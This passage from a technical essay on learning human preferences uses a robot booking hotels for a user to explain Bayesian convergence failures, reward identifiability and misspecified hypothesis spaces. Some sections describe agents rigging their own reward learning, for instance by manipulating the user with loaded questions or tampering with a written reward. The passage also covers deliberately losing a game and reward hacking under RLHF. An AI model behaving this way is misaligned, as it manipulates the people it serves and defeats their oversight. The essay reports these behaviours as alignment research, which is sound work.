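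This second result repairs a step in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). One proof relies on the robot's estimate converging, which the paper states will happen if the prior puts non-zero mass on the true parameters. In the paper's experiments, the true parameters come from a normal distribution, which gives every exact setting probability zero but gives every neighbourhood of every setting positive probability.

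Support does not guarantee convergence when each observation has infinitely many possible outcomes. For example, a die might have a face for every positive whole number, with true probabilities that follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet as rolls accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Freedman later proved that for this problem the posterior fails to converge to the truth for most combinations of a prior and a truth, using "most" in the same topological sense as Belot.

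Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians responded that nobody would ever use a prior like that, so they looked for failures among priors that people had actually proposed. They found one when estimating a quantity from noisy measurements where the shape of the noise is also unknown. They put a standard type of prior on that shape and chose a true noise distribution with three peaks, the tallest in the middle. With enough data, the Bayesian estimate is a fixed distance above the true value about half the time, and the same distance below it the other half. A plain average of the measurements would have converged to the true value.

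Lorraine Schwartz had found a sufficient condition in 1965. It has two parts, which Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, sets out alongside Doob's theorem. Statistical tests must be able to separate the truth from everything outside any given neighbourhood of it. And for every δ above zero, however small, the prior must satisfy:

P(the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below δ) > 0

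The reason is that, as in the finite proof, hypotheses near the truth lose weight more slowly than the rest. Those within δ of the truth lose less than δ nats per observation on average, so after n observations their combined weight has shrunk by a factor no worse than about e^(−δn). The tests ensure that the combined weight of everything outside the neighbourhood shrinks like e^(−cn), for some c above zero. Since δ can be smaller than c, the hypotheses near the truth end up with nearly all the weight. A prior that gives them too little mass "ignores" the data, as *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* puts it.

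KL divergence is a stricter standard of closeness than the one used in the definition of support. If a hypothesis gives probability zero to something that can happen, its divergence from the truth is infinite, even if its other predictions are nearly right. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, shows how a sensible analyst can overlook this, and says he has seen the mistake in work he was reviewing.

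Suppose the most Alice would pay for a room varies from trip to trip, and Rob wants to learn its distribution. His designers supply a guess at this distribution and a number α, which is how many observations their guess counts for. After n trips, Rob's estimate gives the guess a weight of α/(α + n) and the data n/(α + n). If α is fixed, the weight on the data approaches 1 as n grows. But the designers aren't sure what α should be, so they give it a prior and let Rob learn it too.

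The model that Linero analyses (a mixture of Dirichlet processes) predicts exact repeats in the data, and fewer of them when α is large. Exact amounts on a continuous scale never repeat, so Rob takes each new amount as evidence for a larger α, which means more trust in the guess. The effect of this depends on the tail of the prior on α, even though all three priors considered here have full support. With a half-normal prior, α grows more slowly than n, and the guess's weight shrinks towards zero. With a heavy-tailed half-Cauchy prior, α outgrows n and Rob ends up certain of his designers' guess, whatever Alice does. With an exponential prior, α grows in proportion to n. If that prior has a mean of 1, so that the designers expect their guess to be worth a single observation, the guess keeps about 32% of the weight forever.

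A posterior can still converge when the prior fails Schwartz's condition. The half-normal prior is one example, and Kleijn gives another problem in which no prior meets the condition but the posterior converges. If Alice's reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, full support is enough for convergence, but if it can be any function, the designer also has to examine how the prior spreads its mass around the functions that might be true.

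### When questions cost more than they are worth

So far Rob has received evidence without having to do anything to get it. Milli and colleagues make the same assumption. In their simplified model, the person gives an order at every step, and the robot never has to choose between learning her preferences and earning reward. If questions burden Alice, an agent that meets the first three conditions may decide to stop learning.

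Suppose Rob has his original two hypotheses, price and quiet, with β = 1 and a 30% prior for quiet. Before each booking he can ask Alice to tap the hotel she likes better. The first question is worth 0.34, because a tap on the Garden would change his booking. If she taps the Garden, a second question is worth 0.16. If she taps it again, Rob is 82% sure that she wants quiet. He would still book the Garden even if she then tapped the Station, so a third question is worth nothing by itself. If each question reduces utility by 0.1, he stops asking after two taps on the Garden. An Alice who really wants a low price would tap the Garden twice by mistake about 7% of the time. Rob would then book the wrong hotel on every later trip, unless he got other evidence.

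Rob keeps asking for longer if he plans further ahead. When q, his probability for quiet, is 82%, two taps on the Station would change his mind, and that chance justifies asking if each question lowers his payoff by 0.05. If he also counts future trips and values each at 95% of the one before, all of them together count as 20 trips. A perfect answer is then worth at most 20 · (1 − q), so if each question lowers his payoff by 0.1, he stops by the time q reaches 99.5%. The confident Rob of the off-switch game never starts asking if a question lowers his payoff by more than 0.5.

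In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988), the economists Easley and Kiefer studied a decision-maker who can give up reward now for information that may pay off later. Under general conditions the decision-maker's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the true parameter, and in some cases the best strategy leaves learning incomplete. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) derives an explicit stopping rule for a model with two possible states and a fee F for each experiment. Once the probability μ of one state satisfies 2μ(1 − μ) ≤ F, no experiment is worth its fee. With a fee of 0.02, that happens at about 99% certainty. An agent in this model can also stop experimenting and later resume, so an observer cannot conclude from a pause that learning is over.

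If Alice's preferences change over time, an agent that stops asking also loses what it knew. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) finds that an optimal learner either falls into a repeating cycle of checks or stops checking altogether. If it stops, its beliefs drift back to the long-run average. Rob would then know how often Alice tends to want quiet, but not whether she wants it now.

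Stopping is reasonable if Rob's probabilities are accurate. If they are wrong, he has just cut off the evidence that would have corrected him.

Designers can get around this by making Rob ask on a schedule. Suppose he must ask on every trip whose number is a perfect square. He asks ten times in the first hundred trips, and the share of trips with a question falls towards zero, but the questions never run out. If each one is as informative as the choices in the finite example, Rob eventually learns the truth, and asking barely reduces the average value of a trip in the long run. But he learns slowly, and after a hundred trips the odds in favour of the truth are typically only 28 to 1. Rob would also calculate that he should skip most of these questions, so the schedule has to be a rule that he can't override.

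### When the agent can influence the answers

Rob may also be able to affect what Alice says. Suppose he can ask either a neutral question or a loaded one about street noise that makes her say she wants quiet, whatever she prefers. If Rob has the right human model, he learns nothing from the loaded question, because both hypotheses predict the same answer. But suppose his designers wrote an update rule that takes all answers at face value, while his planner can foresee how the wording will affect her answer. Satisfying a quiet-loving Alice scores 3 and satisfying a price-loving one scores only 2, so Rob gets a higher score by his own estimate if he asks the loaded question and books the Garden. If Alice wants a low price, she gets a hotel worth 1 to her instead of 2.

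Which way Rob pushes Alice depends on the overall level of the scores, which he cannot learn from her choices. If the designers had added 2 points to both hotels' scores under the price hypothesis, Rob would have preferred to talk her into caring about price.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that rule out such behaviour to different degrees. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions R, given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from learning which environment μ the agent is in:

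P(R | h) = the sum over μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

An environment here includes how people would respond to anything the agent did. The reward function is then a fact about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. The weaker property is that the learning process is unriggable, meaning that the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by probability, is the same whatever it plans to do.

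An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one published example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

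Armstrong and colleagues base their experiments on a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. On a small grid, an agent can collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it is medicine. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The agent learns its career from whichever parent it reaches first, and the father is closer. The researchers compare this standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose proper career is whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her. They score both agents by the mother's answer.

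| What the agent believes about the parents | Type of process | What the standard agent does | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
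| They agree, but on an unknown career | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent can predict the answer. But until it hears the answer, its learning rule keeps the probability of banking at 50%, and a 50% chance of 10 is worth more than a certain 1. Asking takes only a few steps here, so this agent avoids evidence for a different reason from the Rob who stopped asking to spare Alice. In the first row, the agent makes the opposite mistake and walks over to get an answer it already knows.

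An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a loss that is certain under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother carried a penalty of 1 under both the banker and doctor reward functions. In the one-step version of the first case, the agent would still ask her, because it would get 9 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent to accept such a loss, and that every riggable process would do so after some relabelling of its reward functions.

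In an assistance game, Alice's reward function is fixed before Rob acts, and he treats her behaviour as evidence about it. His learning is therefore uninfluenceable if he updates exactly and his human model is right. That model has to cover how Alice responds to his wording, timing and choice of options, so the third condition on the checklist is more demanding than it may have looked. Rob must also be unable to change her preferences.

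Where those assumptions fail, the counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own. If its goal is instead the reward function that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. But designers must then define precisely, in advance, what counts as asking Alice and what counts as her answer. If they leave those definitions open to later correction, the problem returns because, in the researchers' judgement, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

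## Checking that feedback can tell rival preferences apart

Even if Rob has the right human model and his hypothesis space includes the truth, he may never learn what Alice wants, because a rival hypothesis may predict exactly the same feedback as the true one. This breaks the second condition on the checklist. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) calls two such hypotheses observationally equivalent.

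Suppose Rob has narrowed Alice's preferences down to two possibilities. Either she likes quiet, which he thinks is 70% likely, or she likes luxury. A hotel with the feature she likes is worth 2 to her and any other hotel is worth 0. So far, every quiet hotel she has been offered was also luxurious and expensive, and every loud one was plain and cheap. With β = 1, both hypotheses give her an 88% chance of tapping the quiet, luxurious hotel and a 12% chance of tapping the other. Whichever she taps, Bayes' rule multiplies Rob's odds by 1:

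odds after 1,000 choices = (0.70 / 0.30) × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 0.70 / 0.30

After a thousand choices, Rob still gives the quiet hypothesis the 70% probability his designers set. Then a cheap, quiet hotel opens, and Alice chooses it over a loud, luxurious one. This choice had a probability of 88% under the quiet hypothesis and only 12% under the luxury hypothesis, so Rob's probability for quiet rises to about 95%.

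### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Researchers have known about this problem since the first work on IRL. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given way of acting is optimal, and said that a key issue is that there are so many of them.

The most extreme example is a constant reward. If Alice doesn't care about anything, everything she could do is optimal, so a robot that assumes she is perfectly rational can never rule out indifference. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that further observations don't help. They add that no method can be sure of detecting indifference, because an indifferent person might happen to act just like someone who likes quiet, and a method that always recognised indifference would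 then misjudge the person who likes quiet. They therefore require a method to be right only about people who care about something. A noisily rational model avoids this problem, because an indifferent Alice would tap at random and Rob would soon notice.

Rob also cannot learn the units in which Alice's preferences are measured. For any positive α and any constant c, Amin and Singh prove that these two reward functions have the same optimal behaviour in every environment:

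R and α · R + c

We can turn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3, without changing anything about the person. But if Alice is noisily rational, her choices depend on β · r, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Rob can therefore learn the scale of her rewards only if he already knows β. This is a mild case of the general difficulty of separating what people want from how well they choose.

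Decisions that unfold over several steps bring another ambiguity, called potential shaping. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping never changes which policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, shaping and positive linear rescaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed not to make the optimal policy worse. Shaping is safe because, over an endless sequence of steps, the added terms cancel to leave −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

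For example, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 5 when Alice is on a train and 0 otherwise. Boarding then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her reward. Getting off at the next step subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5 at the time she boards, so the two cancel. Rob cannot tell from her journeys whether she loves boarding trains and hates leaving them, or doesn't care about either.

Chance creates a further ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. Suppose the Garden puts 80% of its guests in quiet rooms and 20% over the bar, and Alice finds out which she has only after booking. Here are three reward functions that fit all her bookings equally well:

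| Reward function | Quiet room | Room over the bar | Average for booking the Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Her decision to book depends only on the average, so Rob cannot learn from it how she feels about either room.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what a learner could never determine from several common kinds of feedback, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the human. It assumes a fixed environment. A history here is everything that happens from a possible starting state onwards, and a fragment is any finite part of a history.

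| What Rob observes | What he still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Every action that a perfectly rational Alice considers best in each state | Anything except which actions are best |
| How often a noisily rational Alice takes each action in each state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisily rational comparisons of any two fragments | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisily rational comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never be reached |
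| Error-free comparisons of complete histories | At least the same as in the row above, plus positive scaling |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete histories | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete histories, plus positive scaling |

Rob learns more from Alice if she sometimes makes mistakes than if she never does. If she always taps the Garden over the Station, he learns only that she prefers it. If she taps it 88% of the time and β is 1, he can calculate that the difference in value is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Skalse and colleagues stress that this calculation depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Many other patterns of error would not reveal the size of the difference.

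How strongly Alice prefers one hotel to another matters when Rob has to take a risk. Suppose she ranks the Garden above the Station and the Station above a hostel. The Garden is full, but its waiting list offers an even chance of a room, and if that fails only the hostel will be left. If the three are worth 3, 1 and 0 to her, joining the list is worth 1.5 on average, which beats booking the Station. If they are worth 3, 2 and 0, the Station is better. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so even if she never makes a mistake, Rob can't learn which to choose by asking her to compare the hotels, however often he asks. He can find out by asking whether she would rather join the waiting list or book the Station.

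Drago and colleagues say that ordinary learning from comparisons leaves only an added constant undetermined. This fits the table, because potential shaping with Φ equal to k at every starting state lowers every complete history's total score by k. They find that more than a constant is left undetermined when people have several objectives and may call two options incomparable. All these results also assume that the person can see everything she is judging, but human evaluators of AI systems often cannot.

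How much is missing when Rob only watches Alice act? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for rewards that depend on the state and the action alone. They use a version of the noisily rational model in which the person also allows for randomness in her later choices. If π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s, the reward functions that fit are exactly those of this form:

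r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · [the average of v(s′) over the next state s′]

The function v gives the long-run value of being in each state, and it can be any function. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 500 unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so Alice's behaviour provides only 400 independent numbers, which leaves one number per state undetermined. Rob could work out the immediate rewards if he knew how much Alice values each state, but he can't learn that from her behaviour.

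### When the ambiguity matters

Rob doesn't always need to resolve these ambiguities. As long as every quiet hotel is luxurious, he can book the right one without knowing which feature Alice likes. More generally, Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result when used for that purpose.

A noisily rational Alice meets this condition in the environment where Rob watched her. Skalse and Abate show that every reward function that fits her behaviour there ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If she is perfectly rational, the functions that fit agree on the best policies but can disagree widely about the rest. This disagreement is a problem when Rob's planner cannot find the best policy and has to use another one. Rob may not even learn all the best options. If Alice likes two hotels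 equally but always books the first on the list, he cannot tell that the second is just as good.

The guarantee for a noisily rational Alice no longer holds when the environment changes. If the Garden starts letting guests choose their rooms, reward function C from the table would lead Rob to put Alice over the bar. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the probabilities of an action's outcomes, however small, can have this kind of effect. Two reward functions that were equivalent in the old environment can be as far apart as possible in the new one, at a distance of 1 on their scale from 0 to 1.

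A tiny change could matter so much because the theorem allows enormous rewards. Suppose a quiet room is worth 2 − 0.2k and a room over the bar is worth 2 + 0.8k. If 20% of rooms are over the bar, the average is 2 for every k. If the share rises to 21%, the average becomes 2 + 0.01k, which is 12 when k is 1,000 and −8 when k is −1,000. But if Rob's designers have good reason to limit all rewards to between −10 and 10, k must lie between −15 and 10, and the same change moves the average by at most 0.15. The worst case is therefore much less alarming for a system with a well-founded limit on how strongly people can feel about any outcome.

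A similar theorem covers changes in the discount factor. Suppose Rob has learned the version of Alice's preferences in which she loves boarding trains, and he plans more patiently than she does, with γ = 0.99. Boarding still adds 4.5, but getting off subtracts 4.95, so every train journey seems to lose 0.45. Rob would advise Alice against a journey worth 0.3 to her.

New options can also reveal the ambiguity. Suppose Rob must choose between the cheap, quiet hotel and the loud, luxurious one before Alice has expressed any view on that choice. Booking the quiet one is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average. If he asks her first and follows her tap, he gets the hotel she likes 88% of the time, which is worth 1.76. An agent that has kept both hypotheses can therefore work out that it should ask. A system that has fitted a single reward function, as RLHF usually does, would book whichever hotel that function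 scored higher.

As before, an overconfident prior can remove the reason to ask. If Rob had started out more than 88% confident that Alice preferred quiet, a tap on the luxurious hotel would not have changed his mind, and none of her earlier choices could have corrected him.

### Varying the environment

The obvious remedy is to watch Alice in situations where the rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. Amin and Singh study an experimenter who can choose the environments and see everything a perfectly rational agent would do in each. An experimenter who can give actions any consequences can recover the agent's reward function, apart from its units, to within an error ε. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states. Few experimenters have this much control, but Amin and Singh show that when only certain environments are available,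 choosing the most informative one at each step comes close to the best possible plan.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if they differ sufficiently. This difference is essential, because Rob would learn nothing new about Alice from a second city where all the quiet hotels are luxurious. A single environment can also be enough if the person acts in it under two different discount factors.

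Combining different kinds of feedback helps if each resolves an ambiguity that the others leave. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so they also suggest collecting data from several environments.

Demonstrations take time, so the environments for them should be chosen carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give what they believe are the first algorithms for making this choice with a proven limit on the number of demonstrations needed. For each demonstration, the learner picks an environment from a fixed set. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where the expert's best policy is most sensitive to the aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left unclear.

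With n demonstrations, the learner's worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Adding environments to the set lengthens the initial cycling but doesn't slow this rate. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any available environment. More demonstrations in the same set cannot reduce this term.

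Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 small mazes, in which the expert valued three goals to different degrees. A version that skipped the initial cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as simple cycling after 100. The version with the proven guarantee used a third of its budget for cycling and caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. Rob could do something similar by offering Alice only loud, plain hotels. If she picked among them at random, he would know that none of their other differences mattered to her.

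In another test, the learner saw 100 demonstrations in a very varied set of environments and then faced 1,000 new environments. Its worst loss was 0.13 when it actively chose environments from the start, 0.20 when it cycled through them and 0.24 when it stayed in one. Choosing among environments made no difference when they all revealed the same information. The demonstrations came from a simulated expert that followed the assumed human model exactly, with a known noise level, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with people.

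### Choosing the questions

Rob can also separate hypotheses by asking about the right pair of hotels. A standard rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information:

information = [uncertainty about Alice's answer] − [average uncertainty about her answer if Rob knew which hypothesis was true]

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. Rob's 70/30 split between quiet and luxury amounts to 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and his possible questions differ greatly in how much of it they can be expected to remove:

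| Pair of hotels | Chance she taps the first if she likes quiet | Chance if she likes luxury | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and luxurious, or loud and plain | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| Quiet and plain, or loud and plain | 88% | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| Quiet and plain, or loud and luxurious | 88% | 12% | 0.40 bits |

Under this rule, the robot asks about whatever it is unsure of, so the rule works badly if the robot is confident but wrong. Merker and colleagues address a common cause of such misplaced confidence. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. If the robot assumes the person took equal care over both, it will conclude that distance from people doesn't matter much.

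They gave the robot a prior that discards what the robot inferred about the neglected features, keeps what it learned about the others, and puts the weights of features irrelevant to the task near zero. Across 20 simulated settings, this prior beat the standard approach by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

Merker and colleagues also tried telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, both the adjusted prior and the explanations improved the reward the robot recovered, and each made the other more effective. However, the researchers told participants what to aim for and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that targeted questions help once the robot knows where its gaps are, but not how well it would find those gaps in ordinary use.

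The explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, results improved over the first few questions and then declined. If Rob tells Alice to think only about quiet, he learns how much she likes it but not how much she would pay for it.

### When Alice acts to teach

In the earlier example, a person making paperclips and staples chose a mix that taught the robot what she valued. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* examines what happens when a robot doesn't allow for such teaching. The paper's example is a human and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes, but the arithmetic is the same for two nights in a hotel.

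Alice books the first night and Rob books the second, with no chance to ask her anything. She wants either both nights at the Garden or one night in each hotel, in any order. Rob assumes that she books perfectly rationally but without thinking about him. If she wants the Garden twice, she is certain to book it, and if she wants one night in each, she is equally likely to start with either. Let b be Rob's prior for the Garden twice. After she books the Garden, his posterior is:

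b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b / (1 + b)

The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling because it holds however rational Rob takes Alice to be. If b is 20% and Alice books the Garden for the first night, the probability that she wants both nights there rises to only 33%, so Rob books the Station for the second. If she books the Station first, he concludes that she wants one night in each and books the Garden. So when b is below one third and Alice wants both nights at the Garden, she can't get them, whichever place she books first.

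The ceiling applies to a single round. If she took the same kind of trip repeatedly and always booked the Garden, each booking would double the odds, and Rob's probability would pass 50% on the third trip.

The proposed solution is for Rob to assume that Alice is trying to teach him, and that she expects him to draw the naive conclusions above and occasionally book the wrong hotel. If she wants one night in each, she does best to start with the Station, because that makes her wishes unmistakable and Rob least likely to make a mistake. She would start with the Garden only if she wanted it twice. So when Rob sees her start there, his probability that she wants the Garden twice rises to 100%, from any prior above zero.

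For this to work perfectly, each preference must have a different best signal, and signalling must require no sacrifice. The second requirement would fail if Alice wanted one night in each hotel but cared about the order. Alice must also be close to perfectly rational. If Rob hardly ever slips, she gains very little by starting with the Station, so a noisily rational Alice may not bother. The paper's tests are calculations for the block-stacking task, not experiments with people.

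Rob can also go wrong by assuming that Alice is teaching him when she isn't. Suppose his 20% prior is accurate. If he ignores teaching, he always arranges one night in each hotel and is right 80% of the time. If he assumes teaching and Alice does teach, he is always right. But if she books without thinking about him, he is right only 60% of the time, because half of the people who want one night in each will start with the Garden. The paper argues that the teaching assumption still gives people more control, since they can get either result by choosing the right first booking. That is true of people who know the convention. With this prior, Rob is right more often by assuming teaching only if more than half of the people who want one night in each do teach.

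## Checking that the true preferences are among the hypotheses

Rob's designers can give him only hypotheses that they have thought of and that he can compute with. If Alice's true preferences are not among them, the first condition on the checklist fails, and no amount of feedback can make his beliefs correct.

Uncertainty doesn't protect Rob if the true preferences aren't among his hypotheses. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that methods that track uncertainty still fail in this case because they estimate which hypothesis might be correct without checking whether any of them is. Rob's probabilities always add up to 1 across his hypotheses, so evidence that lowers the probability of one must raise that of another, however badly the other fits.

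In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot doesn't represent distance from people, so it treats the push as evidence about the things it does represent, and changes its objective in ways she did not intend.

### Where beliefs go when every hypothesis is false

Suppose Rob proposes bookings and Alice accepts 70% of them. He has two hypotheses about her preferences, one implying that she accepts 90% of his proposals and the other that she accepts 30%. He starts with even odds. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis by 3 (0.9/0.3), and each refusal divides them by 7 (0.7/0.1). In a typical run of 50 proposals, Alice accepts 35 and refuses 15, which gives:

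3³⁵ / 7¹⁵ ≈ 10,000 to 1

Rob is now almost certain that Alice accepts 90% of proposals, although he has just watched her refuse 15 out of 50. If the 90% hypothesis were true, she would refuse 15 or more in only about one of every 13,500 runs. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the 30% hypothesis fits her choices even less well.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the general result. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set that he called the asymptotic carrier, which consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the real source of the data. If D(r) is the divergence of hypothesis r from that source, the odds between two false hypotheses grow like this:

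log-odds of r₁ against r₂ ≈ prior log-odds + n · [D(r₂) − D(r₁)]

Here D is 0.154 nats for the 90% hypothesis and 0.339 for the 30% one. Multiplying the difference of 0.185 by 50 proposals gives the log of odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the 90% hypothesis. The 30% hypothesis is still ahead by luck after 50 proposals about 14% of the time, but this chance shrinks towards zero as the proposals continue.

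The hypothesis with the smallest divergence isn't always the one numerically closest to Alice's actual acceptance rate. If she accepted 62% of proposals, Rob would end up believing 30%, even though 90% is closer. The 90% hypothesis gives refusals a probability of only 10%, so each refusal counts heavily against it.

Berk also showed that when the carrier contains several hypotheses, the posterior need not converge at all. Suppose Alice accepts half of all proposals, and Rob's hypotheses are that she accepts 30% or 70%. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3 with equal probability, so the log-odds take a random walk with no tendency to go either way. The typical distance of such a walk from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, and six more answers of one kind than the other are enough to make Rob more than 99% sure. After many answers, he will therefore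 usually be confident in one of the two hypotheses, although both are equally far from the truth.

| Proposals | Chance that Rob is over 99% sure of one hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, so Rob will eventually lose his certainty and become just as certain of the opposite. Giordano (2025) works through the same problem in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, using a fair coin and two biased-coin hypotheses, and calls it Berk's paradox.

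Exact ties like this are rare, but near-ties can cause the same problem until Rob has enough data. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, show that when two false models fit almost equally well, the posterior from a finite sample can put nearly all its probability on the worse one. If Alice accepts 52% of proposals, the 70% hypothesis is closer to the truth, and Rob will eventually become confident in it. After 100 proposals, however, there is about an 18% chance that he is over 99% sure of the 30% hypothesis.

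Learning has made Rob's predictions worse in this example. He began with even odds on 30% and 70%, so he correctly predicted an acceptance rate of 50%. In the earlier example, odds of 2 to 1 for the 90% hypothesis would have predicted exactly 70%, but Rob's odds kept rising past that point. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that an agent whose response to each new observation shrinks at a suitable rate will instead settle on the mixture of hypotheses that predicts best.

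### Infinite hypothesis spaces and dependent choices

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended Berk's result to much larger hypothesis spaces. The posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the least divergence if the prior puts enough probability near that hypothesis and the space is not too complex. These conditions resemble Schwartz's, but the tests must separate other hypotheses from the best false one, which makes the complexity requirement harder to check.

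Kleijn and van der Vaart also give an example in which a false assumption does no harm. If an analyst studying how one quantity depends on another wrongly assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, the posterior still converges on the true relationship under suitable conditions. Rob could likewise be wrong about the shape of the noise in Alice's ratings and still learn how the ratings depend on price. Whether a false hypothesis space does harm therefore depends on what it gets wrong.

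Both results assume that observations are independent, so they don't cover an Alice who rebooks a hotel from habit. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which beliefs still concentrate on the hypotheses whose divergence from the truth grows most slowly. Some of these conditions concern how the prior fits the process that generates the data. Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence by restricting the prior alone when the truth is not among the hypotheses, so a designer who wants that guarantee also needs to know something about how Alice behaves.

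### Good predictions and bad advice

Suppose a room is about to sell out while Alice is on a flight, so Rob has to decide without asking her. A booking she wants is worth 1 to her, and one she doesn't want is worth −4. Rob uses her acceptance rate as the chance that she wants this one.

| Acceptance rate | Average value of booking | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the hypothesis Rob now believes) | 0.5 | Book |
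| 30% (the hypothesis he has rejected) | −2.5 | Don't book |
| 70% (the truth) | −0.5 | Don't book |

Rob books the room, expecting to gain 0.5, and on average loses 0.5. The hypothesis he rejected predicts Alice's answers less well, but he would have made the right decision by using it. He would also have decided correctly by keeping his original even odds, which gave booking an average value of −1. KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the feedback, regardless of what depends on each prediction. Here the right decision changes at an acceptance rate of 80%, and the hypothesis that fits better puts the rate on the wrong side of that threshold.

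A system that searches for high-scoring options can make this problem worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward r as a mixture of how acceptable an output really is, q, and some irrelevant feature s that the preference data happens to favour:

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

In ordinary outputs, s may vary little or correlate with q, in which case r predicts people's judgements well. But training a model to score highly on r pushes it towards outputs where s is high. The paper gives an example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive during training.

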